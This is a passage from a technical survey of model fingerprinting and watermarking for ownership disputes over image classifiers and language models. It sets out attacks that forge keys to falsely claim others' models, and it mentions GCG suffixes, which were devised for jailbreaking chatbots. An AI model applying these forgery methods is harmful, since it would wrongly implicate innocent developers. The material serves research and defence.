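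As with the coin-flip model, such tiny p-values depend on a false assumption about independently trained models, here that their training gives them no information about the owner's images. A model trained on similar images can learn the same general patterns.

Independent models can also resemble each other because many developers now start from a large public model and fine-tune it. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned one version of CLIP, a public model trained on captioned pictures, as the source model. For the independent model, they fine-tuned a different version of CLIP on other images. Dataset inference flagged the independent model as stolen in both of their experiments, with p-values of $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-8}$.

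Their own method, also called Holmes, tries to discount the features the models share. The owner adds a small pattern and a false label to the training images the source learned best, then fine-tunes the source on the altered training set. This version keeps the general patterns but loses much of what was particular to the owner's data. The owner also fine-tunes the public base model on the training data without the best-learned images, as an example of a model that is related but not stolen. A small classifier then learns which differences in output point to the source. Holmes detected every kind of theft in the two main experiments and cleared the independent CLIP models, with p-values of 0.20 and 0.99. When the researchers left out either of the two extra models, the method wrongly flagged the independent CIFAR-10 model as stolen.

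These tests used only a handful of independent models, and in the CLIP experiments the source and the independent model began from different base weights. Two companies that fine-tune the same public model are a harder case. A key that survives fine-tuning still matches after someone adjusts the source's weights a little. If the source is itself a lightly fine-tuned public model, the public model differs from it by a similar adjustment, and another company's fine-tuned version differs by two such adjustments. The key could match all of these models unless it depends on something the owner's fine-tuning added. To look for inputs that do, the owner can include other fine-tuned versions of the same base among the independent models used to build the key. AnaFP's independent models were all trained from scratch, so its tests do not cover this case.

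Distilled students pose the opposite problem because they come from the source model but may look independent. Zhu and colleagues also tested two fingerprints, UAPs and Metafinger, which correctly cleared the independent CLIP models but missed the distilled copies in both experiments.

A model can also fall anywhere between a distilled student and an independent model. Lukas and colleagues gave the thief correct labels for some training images and the source's answers for the rest. The match rate on the conferrable key fell as the share of correct labels grew. The key still identified copies made with up to half correct labels, but a network trained mostly on correct labels has learned little from the source, and its match rate moves towards that of an independent model.

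## Keys built to match other people's models

An honest owner wants independent models to give different answers on the key, but a dishonest accuser can pick inputs that unrelated models mislabel in the same way. Liu and colleagues fitted 16 schemes into one checking procedure and used such keys to claim ownership of models that were not copies, including the one behind a commercial service.

Recent fingerprinting methods still don't address this risk. Yang and colleagues designed AnaFP for a dispute between an honest owner and a thief, and *LiteGuard* (2026) assumes the same kind of dispute.

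### Accuser, suspect and judge

Liu and colleagues describe three parties. The accuser has a source model and claims that someone derived another model from it. The suspect runs that other model. The judge can run the source model and send queries to the suspect model.

The accuser prepares a claim by choosing the key and publishing a commitment to the key and the source model. A commitment is a short code computed from the files. It doesn't reveal them, but the accuser cannot later exchange them for others, because the code would no longer fit. A public noticeboard records the time of publication. In a dispute, the judge accepts the claim if

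1. the source model's match rate exceeds the decision threshold,
2. the suspect model's match rate exceeds it too,
3. the commitment fits the files that the accuser hands over, and
4. the commitment is older than the suspect's own, if the suspect has one.

If the keys are supposed to have wrong labels, the judge also checks that they do. Otherwise the accuser could submit ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

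Among the surveyed schemes, only DAWN explicitly requires a timestamp. Liu and colleagues included one in every scheme to test their attack under the hardest conditions.

### What a timestamp prevents

Without a timestamp, an accuser can look at the suspect model first and fit the key to it. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) describes this for a watermark in which each answer encodes one bit. A claimant who already knows the answers can decide afterwards which count as 0 and which as 1, and so read any message out of any model. *MeMark* (2026) measured the effect on a watermark stored in a network's internal signals. A claimant who could only adjust the inputs recovered 18 of 32 bits, about what guessing would give. When the claimant could also inspect the model and then choose which signals to read and what values to expect, they recovered all 32.

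If accusers must commit to a key before the suspect model exists, they cannot build the key by inspecting that model. But an accuser who relies on transfer does not need to inspect it. If the key inputs fool most models for a task in the same way, they will probably fool the next one too, so the accuser can register the key now and use it against any developer who registers later. Liu and colleagues assume that the accuser knows nothing about the suspect model's parameters, design or training settings. The accuser needs only data from the same distribution as the suspect's training data.

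A timestamp also doesn't limit how many keys one person registers, and *MeMark* warns that registering many makes a later match more likely. If each key had a 0.1% chance of matching a given independent model, and these chances were independent, 1,000 keys would give a 63% chance of at least one match. *Robust GNN Watermarking via Implicit Perception of Topological Invariants* (2025) therefore asks claimants to commit to the key, the threshold, the calibration method and any rule for combining several keys. If more than one claimant passes, the result is inconclusive, even if one of them registered first.

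### How the accuser makes the key

The conferrable key of Lukas and colleagues shows how little the accuser has to change. Instead of excluding inputs that independent models match, the accuser looks for them:

1. The accuser trains a source model and several more models for the same task.
2. The accuser runs the iterated attack for 100 steps on all of them together, using an ensemble objective in which the source's loss counts as much as the average of the others.
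3. The accuser records the wrong labels as key labels, publishes the commitment and waits.

The result has the same form as an honest fingerprint, so the judge cannot tell them apart by checking whether the inputs are adversarial.

The same method works against watermarks. The accuser alters images until the source model returns the wrong labels, instead of fine-tuning the model to return random labels as in the scheme of Adi and colleagues. Random labels protect independent developers only if the owner fixes the images before drawing the labels. An accuser who draws a random label first can adjust the image until several models return it.

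DAWN ties its labels to the images more closely, but the accuser can get round that too. It watermarks models that clients query over a network by returning wrong answers to a small share of queries. If a client trains a copy on the answers, the copy learns the wrong ones too, and the owner can use them as a key. A secret code and the image together determine each wrong label. DAWN is supposed to give slightly altered images the same label, so that clients can't spot wrong answers by making small changes to an image. The accuser can therefore compute the label first and then alter the image slightly to push other models towards that label. In tests by Liu and colleagues, more than 88% of the altered images kept their DAWN label, and an accuser could discard the rest.

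Keys with correct labels are even easier to forge. Liu and colleagues point out that, for frontier stitching and BlackMarks, the accuser can use inputs that every accurate model classifies correctly. They did not run this attack, but a suspect model with 86% accuracy would match about 86 of 100 ordinary photographs, more than the 59 that frontier stitching requires.

None of this takes much computing. On a single graphics processor, each extra CIFAR-10 model took 18 minutes to train and the key took about 14 minutes to make. Liu and colleagues used ten extra models, so the total is a little over three hours, not counting the time to train the source model.

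### Three rules for the threshold

Whether a forged key succeeds depends on the decision threshold. The judge has to set it before hearing any claim and apply it to everyone. To do so, the judge acts as an honest owner would, training a source model, making a key for it and measuring how other models do on that key. Liu and colleagues compare three rules:

- The independent threshold is the highest match rate among several independent models. It catches most copies, but another independent model could easily exceed it. If the judge tests ten models and the suspect's is a random draw from the same population, it has a one in eleven chance of beating them all.
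- The extracted threshold is the lowest match rate among several extracted copies. This makes false claims difficult, but a thief has to lower a copy's match rate only slightly to escape.
- The mixed threshold is an average over independent models and extracted copies. In the published figures it lies exactly halfway between the other two. Liu and colleagues consider it the most sensible choice in practice.

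The extracted threshold in these tests is especially strict. Liu and colleagues made their extracted copies by fine-tuning the source model on its own answers, so the copies stayed very close to the source. Copies trained from scratch would probably match less of the key and give a lower threshold.

All three rules have the same weakness, because the judge calibrates them on honest keys. On CIFAR-10, the highest match rate of an independent model on an honest conferrable key was 28%. That figure does not measure how often independent models match a key designed to match them.

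### Results on photographs

Liu and colleagues split the CIFAR-10 training data into two non-overlapping halves. They trained the accuser's model, a wide ResNet with 89.3% accuracy, on one half and the suspect's model, a ResNet-34 with 86.3% accuracy, on the other. Each key had 100 inputs, and each pixel value could be changed by at most 16 on the 0–255 scale. The results are averages of five runs.

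The table includes the random labels of Adi and colleagues, DAWN, the conferrable key, and two more watermarks, EWE and the blind watermark. EWE gives all its key images the same wrong label and ties the watermark to features that the model needs for its ordinary task, so removing the watermark makes the model less accurate. The blind watermark uses key images that look almost the same as ordinary training images.

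| Scheme | Independent threshold | Mixed threshold | Extracted threshold | Independent model's match rate on the forged key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 10.0% | 29.0% | 48.0% | 94.3% |
| EWE | 1.8% | 32.9% | 64.0% | 69.3% |
| Blind watermark | 23.0% | 61.5% | 100.0% | 94.3% |
| DAWN | 1.0% | 38.5% | 76.0% | 69.3% |
| Conferrable key | 28.0% | 57.5% | 87.0% | 94.3% |

Every forged key scored above the mixed threshold. Liu and colleagues write that only the blind watermark withstood the attack at the extracted threshold, but in their figures for this pairing DAWN did too, with the forged key scoring 69.3% against a threshold of 76%. The blind watermark's resistance has little practical value because its threshold is 100%, which lets a thief escape detection by changing a single answer.

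The last column contains only two numbers because the attack makes only two kinds of key. Random labels, the blind watermark and the conferrable key need only an untargeted attack, but EWE and DAWN specify which wrong label to use, so they need a targeted one. The five rows therefore test two kinds of forgery against five sets of thresholds, so the evidence is less varied than the table might suggest.

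Liu and colleagues also ran the test on ten classes drawn at random from ImageNet, with a ResNet-18 as the accuser's model and a VGG-13 as the suspect's. They then repeated both tests with the same design for both parties, and again with the same training data. The table gives the suspect model's match rates.

| Accuser's and suspect's models | CIFAR-10, untargeted | CIFAR-10, targeted | ImageNet, untargeted | ImageNet, targeted |
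|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different designs, different data | 94.3% | 69.3% | 72.6% | 87.6% |
| Same design, different data | 98.0% | 100.0% | 93.7% | 97.0% |
| Different designs, same data | 99.0% | 78.3% | 84.6% | 89.0% |

On the ImageNet classes, the targeted keys matched more often than the untargeted ones, although targeted attacks usually transfer less well. Liu and colleagues explain that an untargeted attack tends to push all CIFAR-10 models to the same neighbouring class, while models for the ImageNet classes end up with different wrong labels. A targeted attack pushes all the models toward one prescribed label, which can help the accuser get a match.

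The accuser's model doesn't need to be as accurate as the suspect model either. On CIFAR-10, a source model with 75% accuracy was enough to beat every mixed threshold against a suspect model with 86.3%. A thief may well have improved the copy, so the judge cannot dismiss the accusation just because the accuser's model is worse.

These experiments, including those on ImageNet, use at most ten classes. With a thousand classes, independent networks match far less of an ordinary untargeted key. An accuser could get more matches with a targeted attack such as L2T, which had a high average match rate in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues. L2T was not designed for making false claims, but its match rate suggests that a thousand classes offer limited protection against them.

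### A commercial face service

Liu and colleagues also tried to claim the model behind Amazon Rekognition, a service that detects features of faces, without knowing its design or training data. They trained a ResNet-18 and two other models on CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs, and made a key of 100 faces.

Amazon's Rekognition matched 68.4% of the untargeted key. The conferrable scheme's three thresholds were 21%, 28.5% and 36%, so the judge would have declared Rekognition a copy under any of them. In the five photographs that the paper shows, Rekognition classified each original as a woman with at least 99.8% confidence, and each altered version as a man with between 88.3% and 99.9% confidence.

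The task has only two labels, so every error on this key is a match. Random guessing would match about half of the altered faces, which is already more than 36%. The result of 68.4% is higher than half, so the attack probably did more than make the model's answers random, but random answers alone could account for much of the margin over the thresholds.

Some of the schemes also did not work on this task to begin with, so beating their thresholds shows little about forged keys. For the blind watermark, the independent threshold was 55% and the extracted threshold was 56%, which barely separates independent models from copies. For EWE, the independent threshold (3.7%) was higher than the extracted one (2.0%).

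Dataset inference looks for signs that a model fits the owner's training data. In the honest test, Rekognition scored 0 out of 100, so it probably had not been trained on CelebA. When Liu and colleagues altered the training images they submitted to move them further from the decision boundary, the score rose to 99.9. On CIFAR-10, the scheme was unreliable even with an honest owner. Its independent threshold was 90 and its extracted threshold was 72.8, so an independent model could look more like a copy than a real copy did. Zhu and colleagues found similar false matches.

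False claims are also possible against language models. *SELF* (2025) reports an attack on HuRef, a fingerprint that uses a model's parameters together with chosen input tokens. An attacker who had Llama2-7B could choose tokens that made the unrelated Qwen1.5-7B look closely related to it, without changing either model.

### Is it as hard as preventing transfer?

Liu and colleagues conclude that defending against false claims is as hard as preventing transferable adversarial examples. In their argument, the judge checks that the source and suspect models both return the key label, that the label is wrong, and that the commitment is old enough. An adversarial example that transfers with the same label passes all these checks. Such a scheme is therefore safe only if accusers cannot find enough of these examples, and no known defence reliably prevents that.

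The argument is sound for schemes in which the accuser chooses the key and the judge looks only at the answers, but it need not apply to other procedures. If the judge makes the key, for example, false claims become much harder even though adversarial examples transfer as well as before. Liu and colleagues also write that preventing false claims can be reduced to preventing transferable examples. This reduction shows that preventing transfer would be enough to prevent false claims, but not that it is necessary.

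Some schemes would remain open to forged keys even if adversarial examples did not transfer between models, because an accuser can make one from ordinary photographs with correct labels.

The conclusion also depends on the accuser's data. In these experiments, the accuser always had images from the same distribution as the suspect's or, in Amazon's case, images similar enough to work. Liu and colleagues leave open whether false claims would succeed against a model trained on rare or private data. Someone who trains a classifier on a hospital's own scans may be much safer from false claims than someone who uses a public dataset, but nobody has measured the difference.

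### A judge who tests the key

The obvious weakness of a forged key is that it matches nearly everyone's models. The judge can train several independent models and run the accuser's key on them. If the key matches all of them, the judge rejects the claim.

This is probably the most practical remedy for an image classifier, but it requires the judge to train models for every task in dispute. Liu and colleagues also warn that an accuser could file repeated claims to learn what the judge's models output, build copies of them, and then make a key that matches other models but not the judge's. They recommend limiting the number of disputes or charging for them.

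Rejecting a key only if it matches all the judge's models is also lenient. Keys made with plain attacks on convolutional networks transfer poorly to transformers. If the judge's collection included one transformer, an accuser's key might match every convolutional network but fail on that transformer, and so pass the test. A judge could instead reject any key that matches even one independent model, but this would reject some honest keys, because some independent models closely resemble the source.

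The test works only together with timestamps. An accuser who can query the suspect model before registering a key can use the method for conferrable examples to make one that matches only that model. The key would not match the judge's models, so it would appear legitimate. Liu and colleagues knew of no existing model with a timestamp when they wrote, so models already in use were open to this simpler attack.

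### A judge who makes the key

The judge can also take the choice of inputs away from the accuser. For a fingerprint, the owner registers only the source model, and the judge makes a key from it if a dispute arises. Most owners never go to court, so this saves them the work of making a key in advance. For a watermark, the owner has to train the answers into the model before releasing it, so the judge must supply a key for every deployed model. If the watermark depends on the model, the owner must also give the judge the model.

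*iSeal* (2025), a scheme for language models, applies this remedy by having the judge assign both the queries and the expected responses. The remedy can't be used for DAWN, whose key comes from clients' queries, or for dataset inference, where the accuser can manipulate the training data beforehand. Liu and colleagues consider having DAWN's clients sign their queries so that the accuser can't alter them later, but a client could collude with the accuser and sign altered images.

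If the judge makes the key, the accuser can't deliberately select inputs that match other people's models. But if the judge simply runs an attack on the source model, the resulting inputs may still match independent models by accident. The accuser could also submit a source model whose adversarial examples transfer unusually well, such as a slightly robust one. The judge would therefore still have to use a method designed to avoid matching independent models, and test the key on some of them.

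### Proofs that the accuser followed the rules

Cryptographic proofs let a judge verify that someone ran a given program correctly without rerunning it. An accuser could in principle attach such a proof to the key. Liu and colleagues explain that this fails for watermarks because the procedure begins with the owner choosing some images, and no proof can show that the choice was honest. The accuser can choose adversarial examples at that point and then truthfully prove that every later step was done correctly.

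A proof makes more sense for a fingerprint, because the program computes the key from the source model. But the proof must also cover the training of the source model, or the accuser could manipulate that model to get the desired key. For the conferrable key, the proof would also have to cover the independent models used to select the inputs.

The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) says proofs of training are substantially harder than proofs of a model's answers, because training is long and often random. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) reports that, for a logistic regression, a single pass over 262,144 items took 72 seconds and produced a 350-megabyte proof. It proposes having an auditor repeat the training instead, and estimates that this is about 220 times more efficient per training step than a cryptographic proof for a neural network.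 The owner must then trust the auditor with the training data.

Most such proofs need more computing resources as the number of training steps grows. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) look for a method that avoids proving each step in turn. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) estimates the resources needed for language models with up to 13 billion parameters by adding up measurements of single operations on one training example at a time. These estimates do not show that anyone can yet prove a full training run at that size.

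*ZKROWNN* (2023) lets an owner prove that a suspect model contains a watermark without revealing the key. The scheme assumes that the owner follows the protocol, so it does not protect an innocent developer from a forged key.

### Robust training by the suspect

Developers can partly protect themselves by making their models resist adversarial examples. Liu and colleagues adversarially trained the CIFAR-10 suspect model with changes of up to 16 steps per pixel. Its match rate on the untargeted forged key fell from 94.3% to 32.5%, but its accuracy on ordinary images also fell, from 86.3% to 83.1%. Adversarial training also takes 3 to 30 times as long as ordinary training.

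The figure of 32.5% is well below the mixed thresholds for the conferrable key (57.5%) and the blind watermark (61.5%), but above the mixed threshold for random labels (29%), so the judge would still find against the robust model under the random-label scheme. An accuser could also allow larger changes than the developer trained for, although the judge might then notice that the images look wrong.

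Adversarial training requires the innocent party to accept longer training and a less accurate model in case someone makes a false claim. It also doesn't help against keys with correct labels, which robust models match more often.

### FIT-Print: a target fixed in advance

Shao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *FIT-Print* that false claims are possible because fingerprinting schemes accept whatever answers the source model gives. They first extended the attack from fingerprints that count shared errors to those that measure the distance between two models' outputs, where a small distance indicates a copy. The accuser makes each image easier to classify by taking the fast gradient sign step in the opposite direction. Unrelated models then produce similar outputs because they all classify the image correctly with high confidence.

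The attack's effect varied across the three fingerprints. For ModelDiff, the distance between independent models and the source fell from 0.131 to 0.093 on dog photographs, below the average of 0.108 for real copies. For Zest, it fell from 0.177 to 0.114, still above the copies' average of 0.095. For SAC, it hardly changed, but SAC could barely distinguish independent models from copies even without an attack.

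Their remedy, FIT-Print, requires the owner to choose a target before making the key. The target is a string of 256 bits, such as a 16-by-16-pixel black-and-white logo. The owner alters a set of images until the source model's outputs encode this string, also using some models derived from the source so that copies will encode it too. The owner then registers the model, the images and the target with a trusted third party. To check a suspect model, the third party reads the 256 bits from its outputs and counts how many differ from the target.

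The bits can be read in two ways. FIT-ModelDiff gets one bit from each pair of original and altered images. The bit is positive if the cosine similarity between the model's outputs for the two images is at least 0.924, and negative otherwise. FIT-LIME divides an image into 256 rectangles, covers random selections of them and estimates how each rectangle affects the model's uncertainty. The sign of that effect gives the bit.

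The check classifies a model as derived if at most 31.6% of the bits are wrong, which allows 80 errors out of 256. Shao and colleagues calculate this limit by treating each bit of an independent model as a fair coin flip. Under that assumption, the chance of 80 errors or fewer is below one in a billion.

### How far the FIT-Print tests go

Shao and colleagues trained four source models, using two network designs and two datasets (flowers and dog breeds), and derived 12 models from each. Both versions of FIT-Print matched all 48 derived models to their sources. Neither version produced a false match in 144 checks of a model against a source it did not come from. IPGuard produced false matches in 30.6% of these checks and SAC in 39.6%.

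The 144 checks provide less evidence than 144 independent checks would, because they use the same 48 models three times each, and those models come from only four sources. In two thirds of the checks, the model's source had been trained on the other dataset, which makes a match less likely. No check involved two sources with the same design and training data but different starting weights, although such models are the most likely to match by accident.

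Shao and colleagues also tested FIT-Print against a dishonest owner who added independent models to the optimisation, as Liu and colleagues' accuser does. The error rates of other independent models hardly changed, and all stayed above the limit. This is the most direct evidence for FIT-Print, but it covers only one attack. The researchers support it with the general observation that targeted adversarial examples transfer poorly. That observation holds less well for attacks such as L2T, which nobody seems to have tried on FIT-Print.

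The coin-flip calculation cannot fill this gap because it assumes that the accuser's images do no better than chance on an independent model, which is what a false accuser tries to change. Shao and colleagues acknowledge having no formal proof of resistance. Their measurements also depart from the assumption when a service returns only labels instead of probabilities. Independent models then got 36.9% of the bits wrong on average with FIT-ModelDiff and 39.9% with FIT-LIME, compared with the 50% expected from coin flips. For 256 bits, 36.9% is about 94 errors, not far above the 80 allowed. None of the independent models matched, but the margin is much smaller than the calculation predicts.

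The formula for FIT-ModelDiff also makes a false claim easy if the owner may choose any target. An accuser could register a target in which every bit is positive and leave all the images unaltered. The two images in each pair would then be identical, so any model would give them identical outputs, making every bit positive and the match perfect. A logo with up to 80 negative bits would work too. Shao and colleagues tried three targets (a tick, a drawing of a file and a pen, and random noise) but did not test this case. The third party could prevent it by drawing the target at random, since unaltered images would then get about half the bits wrong.

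FIT-Print therefore still needs a third party that does more than record dates. Shao and colleagues concede that no such institution exists yet, and suggest that patent offices or AI regulators could take on the role.

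## Keys for language models

A language model takes text and returns text. This changes how an owner makes a key. It also changes what counts as a match, because the answer no longer comes from a fixed list of labels.

### What changes with text

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or parts of words. To write an answer, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. A token cannot be changed slightly, as a pixel can, so the gradient steps used on images do not carry over directly. The usual alternative is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which was developed to make chatbots comply with harmful requests. GCG adds a short string of tokens to a prompt, uses the gradient to estimate which replacement tokens would make the wanted answer more likely, tries a sample of them and keeps the best. The resulting string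 usually looks like gibberish. The size of the alteration is limited by the number of tokens added.

The answers also vary. Most services pick each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how often they pick unlikely ones, so the same model may match a key input once and miss it the next time. A service can also put hidden instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's text, and the key's owner doesn't know what they contain.

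Language models share base models far more often than image classifiers do. *ProFLingo* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the model-sharing site Hugging Face held over 15,000 models related to Llama 2 in April 2024. Some keys therefore identify one exact model, while others identify any model derived from it.

### TRAP: a random number that isn't random

*TRAP* (Gubri, Ulmer and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a model is exactly the source model. The key is a request for a random number, with a suffix that makes the source model return a number chosen in advance.

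1. The owner draws a target number at random, such as 314.
2. The owner writes a request for a random string of that many digits and adds 20 tokens to it.
3. GCG adjusts these tokens for 1,500 steps, and the owner keeps the version that makes the target most likely.
4. Throughout, the method rejects tokens that could spell out the target. The list has 445 words, including digits, number words in six languages, months and names of shapes.

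Gubri and colleagues chose the large number of steps so that the suffix would overfit to the source model, as plain iterated attacks on images do, and not work on other models.

They made 100 suffixes for each target length on each of three source models, Llama-2-7B-chat, Guanaco-7B and Vicuna-7B (7B means 7 billion parameters). They then collected ten answers per suffix from ten models: the 7B and 13B versions of the same three families, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Claude Instant. The ranges below cover the three source models.

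| Digits in the target | Chance match | Source returns the target | Reported false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1% | 96.0% to 100% | 0.10% to 0.83% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 95.2% to 100% | 0.01% to 0.20% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 75.5% to 96.0% | 0.001% |

The paper's headline claim of a true positive rate above 95% and a false positive rate below 0.2% is for four-digit targets. A fifth digit makes accidental matches rarer, but the source model then often gets the number wrong.

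Some pairs of models had more false matches than these rates suggest. Suffixes made on Vicuna-7B for three-digit targets produced the target in 4.0% of Guanaco-7B's answers, 40 times the chance rate. Both models are fine-tuned versions of the original LLaMA. With four-digit targets, 25 of the 27 pairs produced no matches, and the highest rate was 1.0%. Those ten matches in 1,000 answers could all have come from a single suffix that produced the target on the second model every time. An owner who relied on that one suffix would get the same false match however often they repeated the question, so a key needs several suffixes.

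### Why the chance rate is not enough

A model that picked uniformly among all strings of $N$ digits would return the target with probability $10^{-N}$. The chance of matching two separate four-digit suffixes would be one in 100 million if the answers were independent.

Real models return some numbers far more often than chance. Gubri and colleagues asked several models 10,000 times for a random string of four digits, without a suffix. Vicuna-7B, Vicuna-13B and Guanaco-13B returned "1234" every time, and GPT-3.5 Turbo did so 1.3% of the time, 130 times the chance rate. Llama-2-13B-chat always returned "4529" under its usual system prompt and "4289" under three others.

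If an owner happened to choose 1234 as the target, every answer from three of these models could match it. Choosing the target at random mostly removes this risk, for the same reason that random labels protect the watermark by Adi and colleagues.

That protection requires a question that carries no information about the label. In TRAP, the owner builds the suffix from the target, and the suffix's text can reveal it. When Gubri and colleagues excluded only digits, one suffix for the target 4713 contained "forty seven" and the Roman numeral XIII. Guanaco-13B consistently returned 4713, although the suffix had been optimised on Llama-2-7B-chat. For suffixes optimised on that Llama model for four-digit targets, the false positive rate was 3.82% with no tokens excluded, 1.35% with digits excluded and 0.13% with the full list of tokens excluded. A second model can thus match a text key by inferring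 the target from its wording, which has no close parallel in the faint patterns added to images.

### What broke TRAP

Changing the sampling settings did little to hide the model. At temperatures below 1, which services normally use, Llama-2-7B-chat still returned the target at least 81% of the time. Higher temperatures hid the model better but made its answers worse. At a temperature of 2, it failed to produce a valid four-digit number in 35.2% of its answers.

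System prompts were a more serious problem, since some that Gubri and colleagues tried made the source model fail to produce many of its target outputs. A service could also refuse prompts that look like gibberish.

In *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested whether TRAP could recognise models derived from Llama-3-8B, a task it was not designed for. TRAP detected 59.6% of the copies that had been fine-tuned or otherwise trained further, and 79.2% of the quantised copies. But among models derived from other bases, it also flagged 50.0% of the further trained ones and 59.4% of the quantised ones.

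These rates are hundreds of times higher than the original ones, but the two sets of rates measure different things. Gubri and colleagues report the share of single answers that match, while Hu and colleagues report the share of models that the whole check declares derived. Under a lenient rule, a small share of matching answers can produce a large share of flagged models. For example, if a check flagged a model for even one match in 700 answers, and each answer had a 0.1% chance of matching, it would flag about half of all independent models. The retest therefore shows how badly a TRAP-based check can go wrong, without showing that half of all answers transfer.

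### ProFLingo: wrong answers that survive fine-tuning

Jin and colleagues designed ProFLingo to find models derived from a given source model. Each key input is an everyday question with a 32-token prefix that makes the source model give a chosen wrong answer, for example that the sun rises in the north. To keep the prefix from producing that answer in every model, they build it from word fragments and exclude the answer's keyword. They optimise it under two prompt formats because the format a suspect service uses is unknown.

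The exclusion is less thorough than TRAP's. The published prefix for the sunrise question contains "norte", Spanish for north. Jin and colleagues acknowledge the resemblance but expect the prefix to have too little meaning to mislead other models.

They made keys of 50 questions on two source models and judged by hand whether each answer agreed with the target.

| Suspect models | Match rate, key from Llama-2-7b | Match rate, key from Mistral-7B-v0.1 |
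|---|---|---|
| Eight fine-tuned from the source | 12% to 58% | 14% to 32% |
| Eight unrelated | 0% to 4% | 0% to 2% |
| One other model by the same maker | 10% (Llama-2-13b) | 70% (Mistral-7B-v0.2) |

Unrelated models rarely matched, but many derived models also matched on few questions. CodeLlama, which Meta had trained further on more than 500 billion tokens, matched on six of the 50 questions. Llama-2-13b, which is not derived from the source, matched on five. Jin and colleagues use a threshold of 10%, which they call arbitrary, and a single answer can change the result when a model is this close to the threshold.

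Mistral-7B-v0.2 matched more of the key than any of the fine-tuned copies. Jin and colleagues do not count it as derived and attribute the result to similar designs, data or training. They argue that such matches are harmless because only the original maker can train such a similar model. That is plausible while the maker keeps the data and training method private, but an outsider who used fully published data and methods could still be falsely matched. The test also had only eight unrelated models per source, so even if none of them matched, the true rate of false matches could be as high as about 31%.

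When Jin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b on new examples, its match rate fell from 100% to 72% after the first 40. The decline then slowed, and the lowest rate during training on 240,000 examples was 24%, still well above the rates for the unrelated models. The researchers scored this test by searching for keywords, which is less reliable than reading the answers. MiniMA-3B, a model distilled from Llama-2-7b, also had a match rate of 24%, which is promising but comes from only one model.

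### Chain & Hash: answers the owner cannot choose

*Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, an LLM Fingerprinting Technique* (Russinovich, Cai and Salem, 2026) presents a method in which the owner can't choose the answers. The method is a watermark, although the title calls it fingerprinting, because the owner trains the answers into the model.

1. The owner writes ten questions, either strings of random tokens or unusual questions in ordinary language, and a list of 256 short responses such as "Sure".
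2. For each question, the owner computes a cryptographic hash of the question, the full set of questions and the response list. A hash turns text into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same text. Its last byte, a number from 0 to 255, selects the response.
3. The owner fine-tunes the model until it gives these responses, including under many different system prompts.
4. In a dispute, the owner reveals the questions and the list. The judge recomputes the responses and accepts the claim if the suspect model gives at least two of the ten.

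The hash acts like a random draw of labels, so the owner can bound accidental matches without knowing how independent models behave. Whatever an independent model answers, it matches the selected response with a probability of at most 1/256, provided no response on the list is the beginning of another. The probability of at least two matches in ten is then at most

$$1-\left(\frac{255}{256}\right)^{10}-10\cdot\frac{1}{256}\left(\frac{255}{256}\right)^{9}\approx 0.067\%$$

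or about one in 1,500. Russinovich and colleagues give a much lower rate, 0.0045%, by assuming that a model matches each question with a probability of one in 1,000. They base this on the answers of their own four models before fine-tuning, not on a separate pool of independent models.

Both figures apply to asking each question once. Fine-tuned copies may need more attempts before two responses appear. Russinovich and colleagues calculate how many passes through the questions give a 99% chance of success. Most of their fine-tuned copies needed a few, nearly all needed 35 or fewer, and one needed 270 under a particular system prompt. More attempts also raise the risk that an unrelated model produces a false match. Under the assumption of one in 1,000, and with independent answers on each pass, that risk grows as follows.

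| Passes through the ten questions | Independent models with at least two matches |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0045% |
| 35 | 4.4% |
| 270 | 72% |

The judge therefore has to fix the number of attempts in advance, as well as the threshold.

Someone could also make a false claim deliberately, because the judge requires only two of the ten answers to match. Russinovich and colleagues call forgery computationally infeasible, but their upper bound of $(1/256)^k$ is for guessing all $k$ answers. If a claimant can predict a model's answers and they are all on the response list, each new set of questions has about a one in 1,500 chance of passing, and testing a set takes only ten hashes. A timestamp would not help against questions that nearly every model answers with "Sure". Requiring five matches would reduce the chance to about two in ten billion, but the owner would then miss more copies. For instance,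 when a paraphrasing model rewrote the suspect's answers, only two of the ten key responses survived.

After training against system prompts, the models gave the expected responses to random-token questions with a probability above 99% under all seven system prompts tested, including an instruction to talk like a pirate. For an earlier watermark that lacked this training, the probability fell below 4% when the system prompt asked for courteous answers.

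### How far adversarial text and images transfer

In these experiments, suffixes and prefixes made on one language model rarely caused another to give a particular answer. The rates are similar to those of single-network targeted attacks on ImageNet, where the second network also has many possible answers.

TRAP's suffixes still did not transfer when they were made using two source models, Vicuna-7B and Guanaco-7B. They produced the four-digit target 84.8% of the time on Vicuna-7B and 81.8% on Guanaco-7B, but never on the other eight models.

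GCG's inventors had the broader goal of finding a suffix that would make a model start by agreeing to a request, whatever it wrote next. They optimised the suffix on four models at once so that it would work on others. Gubri and colleagues say those suffixes transfer better than theirs because of the broader goal, the additional models and the fewer steps. A suffix that makes many chatbots comply can still fail to produce a false match, because the chatbots need not write the same words.

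Stronger optimisation can also make a chosen answer more likely to transfer between models. Wu, Bai and colleagues (2026) found in *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* that the inputs with the strongest effect on a Qwen3 source model also made independent models return the target answer more often. Making a key harder to remove can therefore increase the risk of accidental matches, as it does for images far past the decision boundary.

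*SIF* (2026) describes fingerprints for vision-language models, which accept pictures as well as text. The fingerprints are optimised trigger images that make the source model produce distinctive text. The low transfer rates for text do not show that such keys are safe from false matches, because pictures again allow small, continuous changes, and two vision-language models may share a public image-reading component even if their language components differ.

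### False matches on newer models

TRAP and ProFLingo date from 2024, and the models in their tests are now old. Several evaluations from 2025 and 2026 measure false matches on newer models, mostly fairly small ones with public weights.

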